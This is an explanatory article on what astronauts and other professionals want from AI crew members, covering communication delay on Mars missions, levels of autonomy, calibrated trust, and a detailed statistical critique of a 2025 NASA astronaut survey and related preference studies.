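# What people want from an AI crew member: trust, transparency and deference to human judgement

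## AI systems as crew members and what it means to trust one

An AI crew member is an AI system that works alongside a human crew on shared tasks, either advising the crew or acting itself, whatever its formal status. Examples include a tablet program that answers an astronaut's questions about a stomach pain and a system that restarts pumps and cuts power to equipment to keep a cabin habitable. Pilots, military commanders and hospital staff encounter similar systems, and researchers have asked people in all these fields what they would want from them. People mostly want a system that is reliable, open about what it is doing, honest about what it does not know, and subject to human authority. The question is most pressing in spaceflight, because a crew far from Earth may have nobody else to turn to in time.

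### Why distance matters

Crews on the International Space Station rely on people on the ground for almost everything. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that at any moment more than 80 specialists watch the station's data, look for faults, plan repairs and follow the crew's work. A Mars crew of perhaps four to six would have to do much of this itself. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum) puts the one-way signal delay at 4 minutes after 90 days of travel and 22 minutes after 480. (Parisi and colleagues give a maximum of 20 minutes, and TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* gives 24.) With a delay of 22 minutes each way, even an instant reply from Earth would reach the crew 44 minutes after a fault began.

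Parisi and colleagues took real faults from Apollo and station missions and worked out how each would have gone with a communication delay. In some of them, controllers would have lost effective oversight of the crew with a round-trip delay of only 5 to 10 seconds. With a delay of one to five minutes, the crew has to make some urgent decisions alone. At around ten minutes, the ground can no longer manage the vehicle from moment to moment, so the crew takes over the tactical work while Earth keeps the planning and analysis. These thresholds are estimates, since no mission had yet produced data on delays above three seconds. The Artemis II flight around the Moon has since operated with a lunar delay, according to Michigan State University's *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (2026), but that delay is still only a matter of seconds.

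One of the replayed faults happened in 2013, when a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut itself down after a low-temperature warning. The other loop could not fully replace it. Flight controllers restarted the pump and started working out what equipment they could safely switch off, but after half an hour they realised the loop was still too cold. Controllers and engineers worked around the clock for 12 days, and astronauts eventually had to replace the pump module on a spacewalk. With a 20-minute one-way communication delay, a crew of four would have faced about 30 alarms by themselves, with two people restarting the pump while the other two decided what to shut down. Parisi and colleagues expect this would overwhelm so small a crew. Engineers hope AI can do some of the work.

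Evidence on how people cope with communication delay comes almost entirely from simulations on Earth. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, reviewed 52 experiments and found 15 that both concerned spaceflight and tested the effects of delay. Only one of the 15 took place in orbit. In that study, three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, six with normal contact and four with a one-way delay of 50 seconds (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016, *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station*). The delays covered parts of a 166-day mission (Larson, 2019). After each task, the participants rated performance and communication quality, and the astronauts also rated the crew's mood. Ratings of crew well-being and communication were significantly lower in the delayed tasks,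 and the participants' answers linked delay with stress and frustration. Mavrakis and colleagues say the study also showed worse task performance, but Karasinski and colleagues do not list performance among the significant effects.

It was a mild test. NASA's operations staff suggested 50 seconds as a delay that would not put the station at risk. The delayed tasks included weekly cleaning, loading rubbish into a cargo ship and spacesuit maintenance. The delay applied to voice, text and video but not to telemetry, so controllers still received the station's data live, which they would not on a Mars mission. The astronauts asked for harder trials, including emergencies. If a 50-second delay frustrates a crew during ordinary work, a 22-minute delay during a cooling failure will presumably be much worse, though a study with three astronauts cannot show by how much.

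Delay does not always make the result worse, however. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to stitch under remote instruction, either almost live or with a 4-second delay. The delayed group took longer and the instructors reported a heavier mental load, but the stitches were no worse.

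### Levels of autonomy

A system's level of autonomy is how much it may decide and do before a human must approve. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a study of AI in military operations, divides this into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what. Engineers have ranked levels of automation in varying detail since the 1970s, and five levels are enough for spacecraft.

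1. The system handles information and the crew decides everything. GigaChat, a Russian language model aboard the space station, turns cosmonauts' speech into notes and drafts their reports, according to EFE's *La EEI utiliza por primera vez tecnologías de inteligencia artificial autónoma*.
2. The system recommends and a human decides. NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which Tarre (2026) describes in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*, helps a crew diagnose and treat symptoms without a link to doctors on Earth.
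3. The system acts when a human tells it to. A robot that Google is developing with NASA would fetch and prepare an ultrasound machine at an astronaut's request and leave the diagnosis to the medical officer, as TechRadar's *Google is building NASA a robot doctor* explains.
4. The system acts within goals that humans have set. NASA's AutoNav software steers Mars rovers such as Perseverance along routes it works out itself. Mission planners choose the goals and receive updates as it drives, according to Mavrakis and colleagues.
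5. The system acts first and humans learn of it afterwards. The station's cooling pump did this in 2013 when it shut itself down.

The pump shows that autonomy and intelligence are different things. A simple temperature limit put it on the top rung, while GigaChat, which is far more sophisticated software, is on the bottom rung. The same system can also be on different rungs for different jobs. A crew might let software close a leaking valve unasked but require approval before it vents a tank. Long communication delays lead designers to give systems more autonomy, because approval from Earth would come too late in a fast emergency. Four people sorting through 30 alarms also have little time to approve actions themselves.

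As of late November 2026, the AI assistants aboard crewed spacecraft, or being prepared for them, do fairly modest work. GigaChat reached the International Space Station on 27 November 2025, after the talking robot CIMON, and runs without ground servers. In January 2026 the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos claimed that GigaChat had made experiments about 20% simpler, according to TASS's *Баканов*, though this is the agency's own figure. Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026) reports that his deputy announced plans for wider use on 28 November. For now, GigaChat prepares crew reports. Vedomosti's *«Роскосмос» расширит применение искусственного интеллекта на МКС* (2026) adds that Roscosmos wants its future station to be so automated that the deputy head in effect called it a drone. NASA and Google have been evaluating a medical assistant since 2025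 on hardware that imitates the station's computers, according to Dagens PS's *Google och NASA utvecklar robotläkare för rymden*. The assistant is a proof of concept, and no unit is cleared to fly. None of these systems controls life support. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, judges that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of a voyage and keep travellers safe.

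### Teammate or tool

People in the field disagree about whether to call an AI system a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that they should not. A perfect teammate sounds appealing, he wrote, but "will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" He prefers the terms supertools, tele-bots or active appliances because they make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control.

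The National Academies committee considered his objection and rejected most of it. It defines a team by interdependence, meaning that the members have separate roles and need one another to reach a common goal. A soldier and a search dog are a team in this sense, but a soldier's helmet and map are not teammates, even though the soldier relies on them. A teammate need not be human, so an AI system can qualify if it takes on a role and others depend on how it performs. Teammates can also differ in authority. In a cockpit, one person may fly and another navigate, with the pilot making the final decisions. Calling an AI system a teammate therefore, in the committee's words, "does not imply loss of human control". The committee also finds the term useful because it lets designers of AI draw on decades of research on what makes teams work.

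This deals with the worry about control better than with the worry about expectations. However a committee defines a word, a tired astronaut will hear it in the everyday sense and may expect a colleague's common sense from the system. The National Academies committee partly concedes this. It observes that people see human qualities even in cars and robot vacuum cleaners, warns designers against human-like features, and admits that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates. It also cites an experiment in which an artificial teammate helped two people control a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could exchange messages in restricted English but did not anticipate what information the others would need, so they had to keep asking for it. The people adapted to its habits, and coordination across the whole team eventually broke down. The software could converse but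 was a poor teammate, which is close to the disappointment Shneiderman had in mind.

There is little disagreement that humans should be in charge. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, told TechTarget that in fields with little room for error, such as aviation, space and medicine, "it is humans who have the final say". He added that nobody can hold an AI system responsible for safety. The term "crew member" is open to the same objection as "teammate", and it makes sense here only in the committee's limited meaning of a role in shared work that does not imply equal standing.

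### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or ignores the system's output. The two often go together, but not always. An astronaut with half a minute to act may follow a diagnosis she does not trust, because she has no time to check it. Another may trust the system completely and still check its output because the procedure requires it.

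Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable the system is. TechRadar reports that in early laboratory trials, the Google and NASA robot found and moved a medical bag 85% of the time. Suppose a robot with that record flew to Mars and a crew member collapsed. A medical officer who trusts the robot too much assumes it will succeed, sends it for the bag and turns to the patient. About one time in seven the bag does not come, and she loses the time it takes her to notice. A crew that saw the robot fail in its first week and never used it again would trust it too little. Somebody would have to leave the patient to get the bag every time, although the robot would have managed about six trips in seven. A well-calibrated crew would give the robot the routine fetching and send a person when a failed trip could be fatal.

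Calibration applies to one task at a time. A crew cannot judge from a robot's success rate with bags how well it would position ultrasound equipment, and TechRadar makes much the same point about the trials. Parisi and colleagues cite past missions as evidence that even a short flight has a better than 10% chance of a safety-critical fault that needs an urgent response. That is high enough to worry about, but a crew might still meet such a fault only once, or never, and so could not learn in flight how far to trust an AI system's advice about it. The crew would need good test results before launch, or a system that reliably signals when a problem is beyond its abilities.

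### What people say and what they do

Surveys and interviews record what people say they want, which may differ from what they choose when they have the system in front of them. Both may differ from what improves their results. Research on communication delay, which is older than research on AI assistants in space, has examples of each of these differences. Karasinski and colleagues interviewed crew members from simulated missions, support staff and researchers, and gathered comments from operations experts. One theme was that people overestimate their ability to handle delay. Someone who has never worked under a 20-minute delay can sincerely but wrongly say that it would be manageable.

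A crew can like having more autonomy without performing well under it. In a 105-day simulated Mars mission that Karasinski and colleagues summarise, the crew reported better mood and more freedom to plan their work when they had more independence from mission control, though communication delay was introduced at the same time, which makes the effect of autonomy hard to isolate. Larson describes a study in which the task scores of Russian crew members rose under high autonomy while those of their European colleagues fell, but the sample was too small to explain why. In a laboratory experiment, teams took longer to repair system failures when communication was delayed, mainly when they communicated by voice. Most crews would presumably ask for instant contact, but the data suggested that it may have led to more incorrect repairs.

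Agencies have started to collect evidence on trust in orbit as well. Brasil 247's *Taikonautas conduzem novos experimentos científicos na estação espacial chinesa* reports that the crew that left for China's Tiangong station on 31 October 2025 took laptop tests there on trust between humans and machines, to inform the design of future spacecraft interfaces. Such a test reveals more about reliance if it makes people choose between the machine's answer and their own, with something at stake, than if it asks them how they feel.

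Stated preferences still have some value. Astronauts know things about living and working in a spacecraft that designers do not, and a crew that dislikes an assistant can stop using it. People interviewed by Karasinski and colleagues said that crews in NASA's ground-based mission simulator similarly ignored messages from mission control that were out of date or irrelevant to their current task.

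## What astronauts and analog astronauts said in a 2025 survey

Researchers have seldom asked astronauts what they would want from an AI system. Anderson (2026) did so in a survey for her doctorate at Colorado State University, reported in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*. She sent a web questionnaire to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office, whose members live and work in simulated space missions on Earth. Between 11 June and 29 July 2025, 27 people began the survey and 25 finished it. The sample is small, but it is about a fifth of the 123 people she contacted.

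### What the survey asked

The questionnaire had 34 questions. The first few covered people's experience of spaceflight and AI, and the role they preferred AI to have in decisions. Anderson then described four situations aboard a spacecraft.

1. Life support: setting the cabin's temperature, pressure and humidity, and rationing food and water so that they last the mission.
2. Routine checks: propellant levels, the accuracy of the trajectory, whether equipment works, and a visual inspection of the craft inside and out.
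3. A failed scrubber: carbon dioxide is rising because the main device that removes it from the air has malfunctioned. The backup is running, and the AI could help to diagnose and repair the main one.
4. A hull puncture: a micrometeorite has made a small hole, alarms are sounding and air is escaping quickly. Without immediate action the crew could suffocate or the structure could fail.

After each scenario, people answered the same five questions: at what level the AI should operate, how reliable it must be, how fully it must be able to explain its decisions, whether a human should be able to override it, and how confident they were in these answers. At one level, "Assistant", the AI carries out commands under supervision. This is close to the third of the five levels of autonomy described earlier.

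The next eight questions were more general. They covered trust in AI where the stakes are high, the importance of explanations, and comfort with AI making critical decisions without people. Four were about how much risk of an AI failure respondents would accept in life support, navigation, emergency response and scientific experiments. The last was whether they would want to help develop and train an AI system for a spacecraft they would fly on. The survey ended with a box for comments.

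Anderson meant the scenarios to become more severe as the survey went on. The last two do, but routine checks are not obviously more serious than life support. The life support scenario also combines very different jobs but allowed only one set of answers. An astronaut might let software adjust the humidity without asking but refuse to let it decide how much each person eats. Anderson argues elsewhere in the dissertation that people may need to be involved in rationing, because an AI system has no moral reasoning and might put the mission's goals above a crew member's health.

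### What people answered

No respondent chose full autonomy as the preferred role for AI in decision-making. Anderson reports her results as percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Subject | Answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience | Analog astronaut | 17 of 27 |
| | Astronaut who has flown in space | 8 of 27 |
| Knowledge of AI | Somewhat familiar | 18 of 27 |
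| Past use of AI or automation where stakes were high | Yes | 15 of 27 |
| Preferred role for AI in decisions | Collaborative | 16 of 27 |
| | Human-driven, with AI as a tool | 14 of 27 |
| | Fully autonomous | 0 of 27 |
| Reliability, in the scenario where most people asked for it | At least 99% error-free | 23 of 25 |
| Transparency, in the scenario where most people asked for it | Fully explainable decisions | 21 of 25 |
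| Helping to develop and train the AI | Yes | 25 of 25 |

Respondents most often chose "assistant" as the AI's level of operation, though answers varied somewhat between scenarios. More of them wanted at least 99% error-free operation in the later, more dangerous scenarios. Nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times. Most said they "somewhat trust" AI when the stakes are high, and few said they "fully trust" it. Most were also somewhat or very uncomfortable with AI making critical decisions without a human.

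Of the 27 people who answered the question about AI's role, 16 chose collaboration and 14 chose a tool. At least three must have chosen both, which is understandable because an AI system can be a tool and still collaborate. Anderson describes the overall result as a strong preference for collaboration over full autonomy. Respondents clearly rejected full autonomy, but only a modest majority supported collaboration, and almost as many chose the more limited role of a tool.

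The survey question was about AI's role in general, and someone who rejects full autonomy in general could still want it for one narrow job. For example, a crew might well want a cooling pump to shut itself down without their approval, as one on the space station did in 2013. So although no respondent preferred an AI that decides everything, the survey doesn't show that they would all reject one that makes some decisions on its own.

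For life support, navigation and emergency response, respondents most often said that only minimal risk of an AI failure was acceptable. More of them would accept moderate or even severe risk in scientific experiments. They therefore distinguished systems that keep them alive from systems that produce data, rather than choosing the strictest answer every time. Anderson concludes that agencies could try more advanced AI in experiments first and keep it under close supervision elsewhere.

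All 25 respondents wanted to take part in developing and training the AI, though the survey's method was more likely to inflate this result than any other. People who give up time in a crowded training schedule to answer questions about AI are probably the most willing to help design it. Crew members assigned to the same flight train together, and Anderson recommends that the AI train with them as another crew member would.

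Twenty people left comments. Software classified 14 of the comments as neutral, four as negative and two as positive. These counts are not very informative, because an engineer can make a serious objection in neutral language and one of the comments was only a message of good wishes.

### What the margin of error means

Anderson calculated how far the sample's answers might differ from those of the whole group with the standard formula for a margin of error:

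E = Z × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here n is the number of people who answered (25), N is the size of the whole group (123), and p is the share who gave a particular answer. Z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. Anderson set p to 0.5, which gives the widest margin. The first square root is then √(0.25 / 25), or 0.1, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 19.6 percentage points. The second square root adjusts for the sample being about a fifth of the whole group. It is √(98 / 122), or about 0.896, and reduces the margin to 17.6 points.

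If half the sample gave a particular answer, the share in the whole group would probably be between 32% and 68%. With a margin this wide, the difference between the 16 people who favoured collaboration and the 14 who favoured a tool is too small to show which view is more common overall.

The formula works badly for nearly unanimous answers, and these are the survey's most striking results. For example, 23 of 25 people asked for at least 99% error-free operation, and the formula gives a range from about 82% to above 100%. The Wilson interval, another standard method, suits such cases better and gives a range of about 75% to 98%, before any correction for the small group. The finding still holds, but "at least three-quarters" is a safer reading than "92%".

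For zero out of 27, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that nobody in either office wants full autonomy. If the 27 who answered were a random draw from the 123, the chance that the first supporter of full autonomy was among the 96 who did not answer is 96/123, the chance for the second is then 95/122, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the survey missed every supporter.

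- With one supporter, it is 78%.
- With five supporters, it is 28%.
- With 11 supporters, it is 5.7%.
- With 12 supporters, it is 4.3%.

By the usual 5% standard, a result of zero out of 27 rules out 12 or more supporters, about a tenth of the group, but not 11. There could therefore be enough supporters of full autonomy at NASA to fill two Mars crews of five, though they are very probably a minority.

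### Who did not answer

These calculations hold only for a random sample, but these respondents chose to take part. Anderson acknowledges that people with spare time, strong opinions or an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer. This could bias the results in either direction, because people who are enthusiastic about AI and people who are worried about it both have reasons to respond.

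A small difference in willingness to answer can matter a great deal. Suppose that 15 of the 123 favour full autonomy. A random draw of 27 people would miss all 15 only about 2% of the time. But if people who favour full autonomy had only a one in ten chance of answering, compared with about one in five overall, the chance that none of the 15 answered would be about 21% (0.9^15).

The two offices also seem to have responded at different rates. Judging by how respondents described themselves, 17 of the 50 analog astronauts answered (34%), compared with at most ten of the 73 people in the astronaut office (14%). Analog astronauts made up 41% of the people invited but 63% of those who answered, so the results lean towards people whose missions took place on the ground, where they could leave the building if the air became unsafe. Only eight respondents had flown in space, too few to show whether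 the experience changes what astronauts want from an AI system. Anderson reports her main trends for all respondents together and does not compare the two groups. She also did not ask about age, sex or similar matters, to keep the answers anonymous.

Anderson writes at one point that the respondents' range of experience makes the results suitable for generalising to the whole group, but at another that the sample size limits generalisation. Her more cautious description, of an exploratory study that can suggest requirements and hypotheses, fits the data better. The group is also limited to NASA, so it excludes the crews of private missions and cosmonauts, who already have an AI assistant aboard the station.

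### A hypothesis without a test

Anderson hypothesized that astronauts would prefer a human to an AI system both for the override function and for responding to emergencies. Her null hypothesis was that there would be no significant difference. She reports only counts and percentages, and does not calculate how likely the observed answers would be if the null hypothesis were true, as a researcher normally would. She discusses the margin of error under the heading of statistical significance, but a margin of error is not a test of her hypothesis.

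A statistical test would hardly have changed the conclusion about override. If astronauts as a whole were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 25 would produce a majority of 18 or more only about 4% of the time, and "nearly all" of 25 is well beyond that. The emergency half of the hypothesis is harder to judge because an AI assistant responds alongside people, so answers about its level of operation do not divide neatly into human and machine.

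Before she saw the results, Anderson had also stated in *Robust Testing and Simulation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Systems in Spacecraft Operations* (Anderson and Simske, 2025), a conference presentation with her adviser, that human override should always be possible and should have the final say. She makes the same case in the dissertation chapter that provided the framework for the survey questions. The respondents may well agree with her for good reasons, but people who train for spaceflight are unlikely to turn down an override when a questionnaire offers it with no trade-off. Asking what they would give up to keep it would have been a harder question.

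### How a discrete choice experiment works

Anderson calls her scenario questions "discrete choice tasks". In survey research, a discrete choice experiment is a particular method for finding out what trade-offs people would make. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making*, which uses the method for medical treatments, explains that researchers describe each option by its attributes, such as how well a treatment works, and give each attribute two or more possible levels. People then choose between whole options that combine these levels in different ways, which forces them to trade one attribute against another. *Patients' preferences* describes the method as the choice-based form of conjoint analysis, a wider family of methods that also includes ranking and rating.

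An AI assistant can be described by whether it is right 99% or 95% of the time, whether it explains its decisions, and whether the crew can override it. An astronaut asked about each attribute separately will presumably want 99% accuracy, explanations and an override. Asking her to choose between pairs of assistants can make her weigh these attributes against each other.

| Pair | First assistant | Second assistant | Her choice |
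|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% right, no explanations, override | 95% right, explanations, override | First |
| 2 | 99% right, explanations, no override | 95% right, explanations, override | Second |
| 3 | 99% right, explanations, no override | 95% right, no explanations, override | First |

In the first pair she gives up explanations for extra reliability, so she values reliability more. In the second she gives up reliability for an override, so she values the override even more. Her third choice shows that she values reliability and explanations together more than the override. Scores of 2 for explanations, 3 for reliability and 4 for the override would fit all three choices. A colleague who cared most about explanations and least about the override would have given the same answers to the three separate questions, so only the choices between pairs show that the two astronauts disagree.

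The method usually adds up scores in this way. *Quantifying benefit-risk preferences for new medicines in rare disease patients and caregivers* describes the value of a treatment as a weighted sum of its attributes. People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers use a model in which the option with the higher total is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. In the most common version, the chance of choosing the first option is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first option's total minus the second's. If the totals are equal, each option has a 50% chance. If the first is ahead by 1, as the chosen assistant is in each of the pairs above, people pick it about 73% of the time. Researchers collect many choices and find the scores that best fit them.

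### What forced choices reveal about medical AI

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 3,000 American adults. The participants imagined having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each saw six pairs of possible visits and picked one from each pair. In one sample pair, the first visit had a clinician present and an AI system that was better than a specialist, but the system lacked approval from the US Food and Drug Administration and its developers had trained it mostly on data from wealthy white men. The second visit had an approved AI system that was about as good as a general practitioner, with no clinician present and no information about the training data.

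Patients were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with an AI system worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised the chance by 19.1 points, about as much as having a clinician present, and one better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points. Official approval added 11.1 points. These figures are averages across many combinations and do not show how people would judge any single one. Asking patients only whether they want a clinician present could not have produced this comparison.

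The results also depend on which levels of each attribute the researchers offer. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021), 1,027 Danish adults chose 12 times between three hospital AI systems, or refused all three. Whether a physician stayed responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the total weight in their choices, explanations for 27.3%, and performance for only 6.6%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that Danes care little about how well a medical AI system performs.

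A simpler reason for performance's low weight is that the worst system Ploug and colleagues offered was as good as a physician, so respondents never risked getting a bad one. In these calculations, an attribute's weight depends on the distance between its best and worst levels. Responsibility ran from −1.9 to 1.9 on their scale, while performance ran only from about −0.3 to 0.3. Ploug and colleagues recognise that including worse systems would probably have changed performance's weight. Bracic and colleagues did include an AI system worse than a general practitioner, and performance had the largest effect in their survey. The two surveys also differ in country, date and wording, so the choice of levels may not explain the whole contrast.

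In a survey of astronauts, too, reliability would seem hardly to matter if the choice were between an assistant that is right 99.8% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time. If the choice were between 60% and 99%, reliability would probably matter far more than anything else. A claim that astronauts care more about override than about reliability would therefore make sense only if it included the levels they had to choose between.

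### Why Anderson's survey cannot rank the wishes

Anderson asked about autonomy, reliability, explanations and override one at a time, so her scenario questions were not a discrete choice experiment in this sense. Respondents could pick the most demanding answer to every question, and many evidently came close. In one scenario, 23 of 25 asked for at least 99% error-free operation, and 21 of 25 asked for full explanations in one, so at least 19 people must have asked for both at some point in the survey.

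An engineer may not be able to make an AI system both easy to explain and as capable as possible. Ploug and colleagues note that the best-performing AI models have tended to be the hardest to explain. Similarly, if an AI system has to pause before each action so that the crew can override it, it will respond more slowly to a hull puncture. Anderson's percentages are good evidence of what these people want when they don't have to choose, but they don't show which wish a designer should give up when two of them conflict. The risk questions come closest, since people were stricter about some systems than others, but nobody had to accept more risk in navigation to have less in life support.

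Some respondents pointed out limits in the survey format. One asked for a comment box beside each question, because the right answer depended on the worst thing the AI could do and whether a human would have time to prevent it. Another wrote that they had answered more as an engineer than as a member of an analog crew. Anderson proposes that a future survey follow its fixed questions with open ones, such as what it would take for a person to trust the AI at a higher level of operation. Open questions would bring out people's reasons and conditions, but still would not make them choose.

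Researchers could run a real discrete choice experiment with NASA's astronauts by adapting an existing questionnaire, as *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* did when it adapted the Danish survey for Singapore. If 25 people each made 12 choices, the researchers would have 300 choices. If these were all independent, the margin of error on an evenly split result would be about 6 points. But choices by the same person tend to be similar, so the true margin would be wider. The extra choices would also add no information about the 98 people who did not finish the survey. According to *Conjoint Analysis*, there is no agreed minimum sample size for such studies. Best-worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists, would be easier to answer. But *Placing the values and preferences of people most affected by TB* warns that it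 usually needs larger samples and cannot show whether any of the items matters in absolute terms.

The researcher would also have to decide whether people may reject every option. *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms* made people choose one of two services, and it cites comparisons in which the relative importance of attributes was much the same with or without an option to refuse. Letting astronauts refuse would still be worthwhile because it could reveal their minimum requirements. A crew member might prefer flying with no AI to flying with one she cannot override, and a choice between two AI systems could not show this.

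## What other professions and ordinary users ask for

Anderson's questionnaire counted how many people at NASA wanted each quality but gave them little chance to explain why. Interviews reach fewer people but let them explain their answers and raise points the researcher had not thought of. Surveys of people who will never go to space help distinguish wishes specific to spaceflight from those people have about almost any AI system they work with.

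### Interviews about an astronaut's assistant

*Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, a 2025 SpaceCHI conference paper by Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, examines what a voice assistant would need to be useful beyond low Earth orbit. The researchers interviewed three astronauts, five engineers, three instructors and four scientists at the European Astronaut Centre. Together, the astronauts had spent about 900 days in space. All 15 people had used a conversational program such as Siri or ChatGPT, and several had worked with CIMON, the talking robot on the space station. The researchers chose them for their expertise and found them through professional contacts, so they are not a random sample of their professions.

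Each interview lasted about half an hour and covered what an assistant must be able to do, where existing ones fall short, and whether the needs differ between the space station, the Moon and Mars. Four requirements came out of the interviews.

- Reliability. One engineer said that things in space operations have to work "ten times out of ten". Another had found every voice system he tried poor. An instructor would keep an AI assistant in a support role, away from spacewalks, until its responses were more dependable.
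- Flexibility. People wanted an assistant that could cope with a changed plan and adjust how it talks. Some crew members might enjoy jokes, while others would want short, military-style instructions.
- Offline operation. An astronaut wanted all the data and functions with him, because he might have no connection to mission control when he needed them.
- Speech combined with visual information. Most liked talking to an assistant because it leaves the hands free, but another astronaut warned that someone waiting for a voice to answer can lose track of what is going on around her. She wanted information displayed in her field of view as well.

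The value of an assistant depended on where the crew was. One instructor saw no advantage in using one for a spacewalk at the station, because the crew can speak immediately to someone in mission control whom they know and have trained with. The instructor thought an AI system would only add a risk of misunderstanding. On Mars, the crew's messages would take many minutes to reach that person.

Most interviewees preferred a neutral, logical assistant, especially in an emergency. One engineer disliked the idea of software that reads his heart rate and speaks calmly to him when he is stressed, though he thought he might get used to it. A scientist found near-human imitations "super creepy". Another engineer had tried giving ChatGPT a character and could always tell it was simulated. He preferred no personality unless it was thoroughly convincing or consistent.

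### How researchers turn interviews into themes

Bensch and colleagues sorted the text of their fifteen half-hour conversations using the six-phase version of thematic analysis that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published in 2006.

1. The researchers read the transcripts until they know them well.
2. They attach a short label, called a code, to each passage that bears on the question. A coder might label the remark about jokes "tone depends on the person".
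3. They group related codes into possible themes. That code could join "wants brief answers" and "adapts to the task" under flexibility.
4. They check each theme against the transcripts, and split, merge or drop those that do not hold up.
5. They define and name the themes that are left.
6. They write up the results with quotations as evidence.

Bensch and colleagues worked inductively, taking their codes from what people said rather than from a preset list. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then compared their work and settled differences by discussion. This protects against one person's blind spots, but a reader cannot tell how much the two coders agreed before the discussion.

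Some studies report a measure of agreement between coders, such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two coders each label 20 of 100 remarks as being about reliability, and make the same decision on 90 of the 100, their agreement is 90%. Had they each chosen their 20 remarks at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time on average (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

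Researchers usually stop interviewing at saturation, the point where further interviews add no new themes. Bensch and colleagues reached it at the 13th interview and heard nothing new in the last two. But saturation applies only to the kind of people in the sample. Three astronauts are too few to show that a fourth would add nothing, particularly one who had been on a different sort of mission.

A theme also does not show how many people hold a view, or which people. Bensch and colleagues quote the three astronauts only on local control and visual displays. The quotations about reliability and human-like behaviour come from engineers, instructors and scientists. These people know the work well, but an instructor's opinion of what a crew would want is second-hand.

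### From themes to design rules

A theme such as flexibility is too vague to build a system from. In a requirements study, researchers work out what a system would have to do to satisfy each theme, check this against earlier research, and name technology that could do it. This takes a lot of judgement. For example, one instructor suggested that an AI could notice during training that a crew member always struggles with one step of a procedure. When she reached that step in space, the AI could show her a video of herself doing it in training.

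Bensch and colleagues classed this as a call for flexibility. Under their guideline, astronauts should be able to skip or reorder steps, choose between short and detailed answers, and change the assistant's style as they go. The assistant may also make suggestions suited to the situation, as long as the astronaut can see what it is doing and override it.

The instructor described what engineers call an adaptive system, which infers what a person needs and changes its own behaviour to suit. The guideline gives priority to adaptable features, which the person changes, and allows adaptive ones only selectively. Bensch and colleagues chose this approach because earlier research had linked adaptable automation to better performance and a lower workload, and because they thought astronauts might prefer to feel in control. The rule is sensible, but it is based on other research and the designers'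 own judgement as well as the interviews.

The reliability guideline goes further beyond the quoted remarks. It calls for clear explanations, a stated level of confidence, and a way to see where each recommendation came from. Bensch and colleagues say that the participants stressed explainability, but the people they quote under reliability complain about systems that were slow, erratic or wrong, and none of them asks for an explanation. Support for the guideline comes largely from earlier studies of trust and from NASA's ethical guidelines for AI, which require AI decisions to be explainable.

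The technical proposal is to connect a language model to stored documents and to a knowledge graph, a database of how things are related, such as which pump belongs to which cooling loop. The assistant would look up the relevant entries before answering and show the astronaut its sources. The whole system would have to run on computers the crew carries. The fourth guideline adds helmet displays, so that an astronaut could hear one step and see the next three.

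Bensch and colleagues then compared five assistants against the four requirements. CORE and METIS, which use this kind of technology, did best, and the same team plans to develop CORE further. The comparison is also uneven, because they judged CIMON's reliability by a disappointing trial aboard the station but credited CORE and METIS with being "designed for transparency and robustness", which is weaker evidence than a test.

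The requirements can also conflict. A more flexible assistant has more ways to give an unexpected answer, and one that works offline has fewer sources to support its explanations. Extra visual information can overload the person it is meant to help. Bensch and colleagues recommend balancing the requirements according to the situation but, as in the NASA survey, people were not asked which requirement they would give up first.

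### What people with military experience said

In 2023 Sonalysts, an American company, was planning a simulated task for research on teams of people and AI systems. It based the task on a US plan to link the sensors of all the armed services so that commanders could make decisions in hours instead of the days they now take. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues asked 13 of the company's senior staff with military command experience what the simulation should contain, and 12 completed the survey.

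In answer to one open question, respondents described what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Two researchers separately reduced each answer to a short phrase, agreed on a common list of themes, and counted how many people mentioned each theme.

| Would build trust | People | Would damage trust | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding its decision logic | 3 | Erratic or apparently wrong actions | 2 |
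| Transparency about data | 2 | Surprise | 1 |
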